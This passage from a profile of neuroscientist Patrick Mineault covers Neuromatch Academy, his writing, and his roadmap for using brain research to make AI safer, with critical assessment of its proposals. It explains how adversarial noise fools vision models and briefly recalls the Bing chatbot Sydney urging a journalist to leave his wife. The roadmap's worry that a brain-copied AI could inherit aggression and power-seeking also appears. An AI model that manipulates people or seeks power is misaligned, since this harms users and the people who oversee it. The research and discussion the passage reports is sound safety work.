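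The organisers compare the 2020 attendance with completion rates of 5–10% for large open online courses. The comparison somewhat overstates the school's success, because its students had places in small groups and had set aside three weeks, while anyone can sign up for an open course on a whim. Attending half the classes is also easier than finishing a course. Mineault credits the pods with keeping students going. He may well be right, but the 2021 school also had pods and its figure fell to 58%. Lockdown probably helped in 2020, when the founders' own pitch was that people were bored and alone.

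In 2020, 94% of survey respondents would have recommended the school to a friend, and in 2021, 88% rated it very good or excellent. Neither attendance nor satisfaction measures how much students learned. But the school enrolled 1,757 people three months after its founders conceived it and is still running six years later, which is the best evidence in Mineault's career that he can help to build an institution.

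### The blog, the handbook and the newsletter

Mineault has written about neuroscience, AI and programming on his blog, xcorr, since 2008. The name is short for cross-correlation, a way of comparing two signals by sliding one past the other and measuring how well they match at each shift. A neuroscientist might use it to check whether one neuron tends to fire just after another. For Mineault, the name stands for bringing together ideas from distant fields.

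Many of Mineault's early posts are practical notes from his work as a scientist. He described writing his thesis in a month by adding about 16,000 words to three finished papers, and he explained new methods for training neural networks. By early 2015 the most popular post was a review of programming tools for scientists who use Python. That February, he recommended a newer tool, the IPython Notebook. Five years later, Neuromatch Academy taught its whole course in notebooks of this kind.

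Other posts are about scientific questions. In *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, on xcorr, he revisited his claim on Twitter that the first stages of vision are nothing like a convolutional network, the standard design for image-recognition software. He conceded that he had overstated it. The question is directly relevant to his own network studies.

Mineault published *Large language models will change science* on 30 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. He started from the premise that nobody could keep up with the literature, since a single AI conference had accepted 2,344 papers the year before. He asked what would happen if every scientist had unlimited access to world experts. Earlier that month he had written a post about the long-term aims of neuroAI, which he adapted for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

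*The Good Research Code Handbook*, from December 2021, is his most substantial piece of teaching outside Neuromatch. Mineault wrote the free online guide to share what he had learned at Google with scientists who spend much of their time programming but never learned how professionals do it. He advises readers to keep projects tidy, split code into independent parts, test it and document it. The automatic check at Neuromatch applied the same principle on a larger scale, catching errors before they reached somebody who couldn't fix them. In 2021 he also taught a workshop on structuring code and data to Harvard's neuroscience doctoral students.

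Mineault publishes his newsletter, *The NeuroAI Archive*, on Substack. He describes it as the home for his more ephemeral writing, but it has also carried essays on AI safety and the future of neuroscience. More of his current views appear there than on the blog.

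## The case that brain research can make AI safer

On 14 November 2024, Mineault gave an eight-minute talk on neuroAI and safety at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, in Bangkok. In the abstract he linked the subject to d/acc, a school of thought that favours technologies which help defenders more than attackers. Thirteen days later he and his co-authors posted the full argument, a technical roadmap that had grown to about 100 pages. It has four premises:

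1. People have general intelligence, along with some of the properties that a safe AI system needs, such as perception that is hard to fool.
2. Those properties depend on the brain's architecture and on the rules by which it learns.
3. Neuroscientists can find out how the brain produces them.
4. Engineers can build the same mechanisms into AI systems, and the mechanisms will still work there.

Few people would deny that humans have some safe properties. These depend on the brain, but also on upbringing, laws and fear of punishment, which an engineer can't copy from a neural recording. Mineault and his colleagues themselves point out that identical twins can lead very different lives. The harder questions are whether neuroscientists can work out the brain mechanisms behind these properties in time, and whether the benefits would carry over to a machine.

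Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng contributed equally to the roadmap. Jan Leike, a prominent AI alignment researcher, and Bing Wen Brunton, Mineault's opponent in the 2026 debate about brain models, were among those who criticised early drafts, and neither signed the roadmap.

The authors' summary of the roadmap's first version lists seven proposals and fourteen authors. The April 2025 revision added an eighth proposal, an "evolutionary curriculum", and a fifteenth author, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, so descriptions of the roadmap differ on the number of proposals. The new proposal draws on the genomic bottleneck, an idea Zador had already worked on. A genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so evolution must have packed an animal's instincts into compact rules for growing its brain.

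The eight proposals are:

- **Sensory systems:** model how the brain represents what an animal sees or hears, and copy whatever makes it reliable.
- **Embodied digital twins:** train models on brain activity and behaviour, then give them simulated bodies in a virtual world.
- **Biophysically detailed models:** simulate a brain from its wiring and the physics of its neurons.
- **Cognitive architectures:** scale up psychologists' models of how people reason under uncertainty.
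- **Brain data for fine-tuning:** adjust existing AI systems so that their internal representations are more like people's.
- **An evolutionary curriculum:** let virtual animals evolve through a series of environments, so that they start life with useful instincts.
- **The brain's loss functions:** infer what goals and rewards the brain learns from.
- **Interpretability:** use neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks.

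Mineault and his colleagues want researchers to pursue these approaches in parallel, since nobody can predict which properties of the brain matter most for safety. That advice makes sense for a whole field, but it is less helpful to a funder who can afford only two or three.

### Making a network harder to fool

The proposal on sensory systems has the most technical analysis. It is mainly about adversarial examples, the altered images used in adversarial attacks. Mineault gives one in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay he wrote for The Transmitter soon after posting the roadmap. A vision model correctly labels a photograph of his dog, Marvin, as a chihuahua. When carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to see, is added to the photograph, the model confidently labels Marvin a microwave.

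One explanation is that networks rely on fragile clues. The shape of a dog's head is a good clue in almost any photograph. A faint pattern in the pixels may be just as good a clue in the training photographs, but a tiny change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either, and there are many more fragile clues than sturdy ones. Evolution seems to have pushed brains towards the sturdy ones. The proposal is to find out how they work and put the answer to use:

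1. Record many neurons in an animal's visual cortex while it looks at images.
2. Train a digital twin on the recordings.
3. Study the twin to find out what makes the brain's representations hard to disrupt.
4. Transfer that to an AI system, either by training the system to imitate the twin or by designing a new algorithm on the same principle.

The recording and modelling look feasible. A typical twin has a shared core, which turns an image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weights those features to predict its firing. Mineault and his colleagues pooled results from ten studies and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

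accuracy = σ(a · log t + c)

Here, accuracy is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the twin captures, t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. By this formula, a twin would reach 80% accuracy after about 3 hours of recording from a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours from a mouse's, and 26 hours from V4, a later area of the macaque's visual cortex.

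A single recording session lasts three or four hours at most, but researchers can pool data from several animals to train the core. In one study, a core trained on eight mice needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a twin of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the roadmap, built with colleagues at Stanford. They trained it on the brain activity of mice watching action films, and it can predict responses to entirely new visual input.

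These figures are a best case, because most of the ten studies tested their models on images much like the training ones, and adversarial examples are deliberately different. A twin could predict a mouse's responses to ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still be easy to fool, so it would lack the robustness that researchers built it to study. In 2024 Mineault and his colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate brain data on a large scale and then tested it on adversarial examples. They recommend recording from animals' neurons while showing them adversarial images, and training twins on the results.

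Four studies provide some evidence about the transfer to AI. Researchers trained networks to recognise images and used recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys to make the networks' internal processing more brain-like. Accuracy on noisy, distorted or adversarial images rose by 9% to 37%. But these studies mostly compared the new networks with undefended ones. To be worth using, a brain-inspired method would have to improve on the usual defence, adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images.

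Mineault and his colleagues made this comparison in a simulation. They used a network that already resisted attacks as a stand-in for the brain, and trained "student" networks to classify simple one-dimensional patterns. With the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% |
| Also matching the teacher's internal activity | 62% |
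| Adversarial training | 68% |

Combining the last two methods added up to one percentage point. That gain matters because getting another point from adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computing power. In a second simulation, with small photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, and eventually vanished. Recordings from real brains are noisy, but a good enough digital twin could help by filtering out some of the noise.

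Mineault and his colleagues conclude that using brain data directly to make AI robust has rather limited potential, and they put more hope in learning principles that could inspire new algorithms. That is a fair reading of their results, but it makes the proposal much harder to test, because nobody can say in advance what those principles would be or how long they would take to find.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have carried the proposal through to a safer AI system. Tolias's digital twin covers only the recording and modelling steps. The 2026 study in which researchers designed images to control monkeys' neurons didn't test whether brain models make AI harder to fool.

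### Why copy a brain that starts wars?

A machine modelled on people might lie, fight and seize power, so Mineault wants to copy only selected traits. He doesn't think choosing a better person to copy would solve the problem, and the roadmap expresses doubt that even Gandhi's mind would be a safe template. In The Transmitter, he recalls Sydney, the Bing chatbot that in 2023 declared its love to a journalist and urged him to leave his wife. Sydney had been trained on internet text written by people, which probably included many of their arguments.

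The case for selective copying is strongest for perception, where researchers can define the trait they want and measure whether they have achieved it. Social abilities are harder to copy selectively because understanding what another person believes helps someone both cooperate and deceive. Mineault concedes that scientists know little about how people simulate other minds or balance competing rewards. This makes it hard to isolate the useful parts of those mechanisms.

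An embodied digital twin of a whole person would leave even less room for selection. The roadmap acknowledges that the twin could inherit aggression and a desire for power, and that people might be unable to follow its reasoning if it ran much faster than human thought. It argues that the twin need only be safer than other routes to general AI. That is the right comparison, but the roadmap has no measurements for making it.

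### Could it make AI more powerful instead?

NeuroAI researchers have mostly tried to make AI more capable, and a method that improves a system's perception or planning could speed up the development of the agents Mineault worries about. He and his colleagues acknowledge this history and say they have looked for work with at least a chance of improving safety without dramatically increasing capabilities.

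It's hard to separate work on AI safety from work on capabilities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, presents neuroscience as a remedy for three weaknesses in AI: poor interaction with the physical world, learning that produces brittle systems, and heavy use of energy and data. Fixing brittleness would make self-driving cars safer, but it would also make autonomous weapons more dependable. Better tools for looking inside a network carry less of this risk, while embodied digital twins carry a lot, because their builders hope for human-like abilities as well as human-like caution. The roadmap would be more useful to funders if it ranked the proposals by how much each might add to capabilities.

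### Does AI still need neuroscience?

Critics have also argued that neuroscience matters less and less to AI. One was responding in an online forum to an earlier neuroAI agenda, signed by the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among others. He wrote that simple systems had kept improving with scale, far more than most sceptics expected, while older ideas from neuroscience contributed less to the results. A defender of the agenda replied that its signatories were experts too, and they thought AI needed neuroscience. The critic answered that "new stuff is needed" had long been the majority view in AI, but was losing support.

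Mineault's own examples don't settle this. In The Transmitter he credits neuroscience with inspiring artificial neurons, reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, all of which are decades old. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, a 2026 citation analysis in The Transmitter, found a real and growing connection between the fields. But a citation shows only that researchers in one field know about work in the other, and they might have built the same system without it.

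The better reply is that the critic was writing about making AI more capable, whereas the roadmap is about safety. Scale can be the best route to capable systems and still leave some safety problems unsolved. In 2024, adversarial examples were plausibly one of those problems. The most robust networks on a standard set of small images had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and they still did worse than people. If scale or adversarial training closes that gap, this part of Mineault's case will be much weaker.

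### Is neuroscience too slow?

The roadmap's authors call this criticism common and justified, and their own figures show how serious it is. They estimate how quickly the number of neurons that scientists can record at once is growing, both for electrophysiology, which picks up neurons' electrical signals, and for calcium imaging, which uses a microscope to watch neurons light up as they fire. If something doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. Over five years, that gives:

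| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded by electrophysiology | 5.2 years | About 2 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | About 9 times |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | About 64 to 1,000 times |

The comparison is rough, because AI performance doesn't grow in direct proportion to computing power, nor does understanding grow in direct proportion to the number of neurons. But the formula for digital twins makes matters worse for neuroscience, because accuracy depends on the logarithm of the recording time. Steady improvement therefore requires exponentially more data.

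Mineault and his colleagues reply that the pace depends on money, and they think enough funding and a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrophysiology to two years. Recordings would then grow nearly sixfold in five years instead of twofold, but would still lag far behind computing power. They also argue that neuroscience doesn't have to keep up with AI, as long as it delivers a few useful safety mechanisms before much more advanced systems arrive. Even if it fails, the tools would still help scientists understand the brain and treat its disorders, which is a good reason to fund neuroscience but not to count it as AI safety.

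In 2025 Amaranth called for ideas on the assumption that very capable AI would exist by late 2027. The roadmap's large projects, which include recording technology, virtual animals and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, are meant for "the next 7 years", or until about 2031. On Amaranth's assumption, most would finish too late. At the estimated doubling times, electrophysiology recordings would grow by only about half in three years, and imaging recordings would grow less than fourfold.

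### From safer AI to faster neuroscience

Mineault's 2026 essays can be read as a response to this problem. In his June essay, *Building AI Neuroscience*, he explains how AI agents could speed up brain research. He describes an AI scientist as a language model with software that manages its memory and gives it access to specialised skills. It reads papers, proposes hypotheses, writes code to analyse data and designs experiments. One such system, from Aygün and colleagues, had already matched the best methods for predicting neural activity.

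An AI agent can check code in seconds, but a brain experiment on an animal takes months and costs a lot. Mineault therefore wants to do as much of the work as possible on computers. Agents would search large atlases of the brain, try out ideas on digital twins, and request a real experiment only when they had a hypothesis worth testing. He counts a dataset as an atlas only if it can be used to answer many questions its makers never thought of. His examples include FlyWire, a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, and the Allen Brain Cell Atlas, a catalogue of cell types.

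This could make analysis much faster, but the plan still depends on recordings, which are slow to make, and on the twins being accurate in situations that nobody has recorded. If a twin is inaccurate, an agent that runs a million experiments on it will mostly learn about the twin's errors.

In August 2026, Mineault examined how earlier plans of this size had turned out. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews a 2014 essay collection in which leading neuroscientists set out what they expected of the coming decades. The Allen Institute in Seattle had promised to catalogue the brain's cells and connections, and it delivered the data. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European effort, tried to simulate whole brains and did badly. The book's afterword, written as a report from the future, describes the public withdrawing its support in the 2020s, but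 the project's leader, Henry Markram, lost his position in 2015.

Mineault blames poor governance, exaggerated promises, and the decision to simulate details that nobody had measured and the project never planned to measure. He concludes that projects that build tools and collect data tend to succeed, even when they end up using a different method from the one they proposed. That supports most of the roadmap's recommendations, but it should make funders more cautious about simulating the mouse cortex unless the measurements come first. He also concludes that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, which is a reason to treat the roadmap's extrapolations as rough guides.

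His emphasis has clearly shifted. His biography in The Transmitter puts AI safety first, but his newer profile at the Roots of Progress Institute says he brings neuroscience to AI and uses AI to accelerate neuroscience, and it doesn't mention safety. The June essay opens with treatments for neurodegenerative disease and the hope of understanding intelligence. Still, the profile also lists an essay called *Accelerating Neuroscience to Change AI's Trajectory*, so he doesn't seem to have given up the original aim. His requests to funders have changed much less. The roadmap already called for large recordings and digital twins, and in 2026 he was asking for much the same things, with AI agents to use them.
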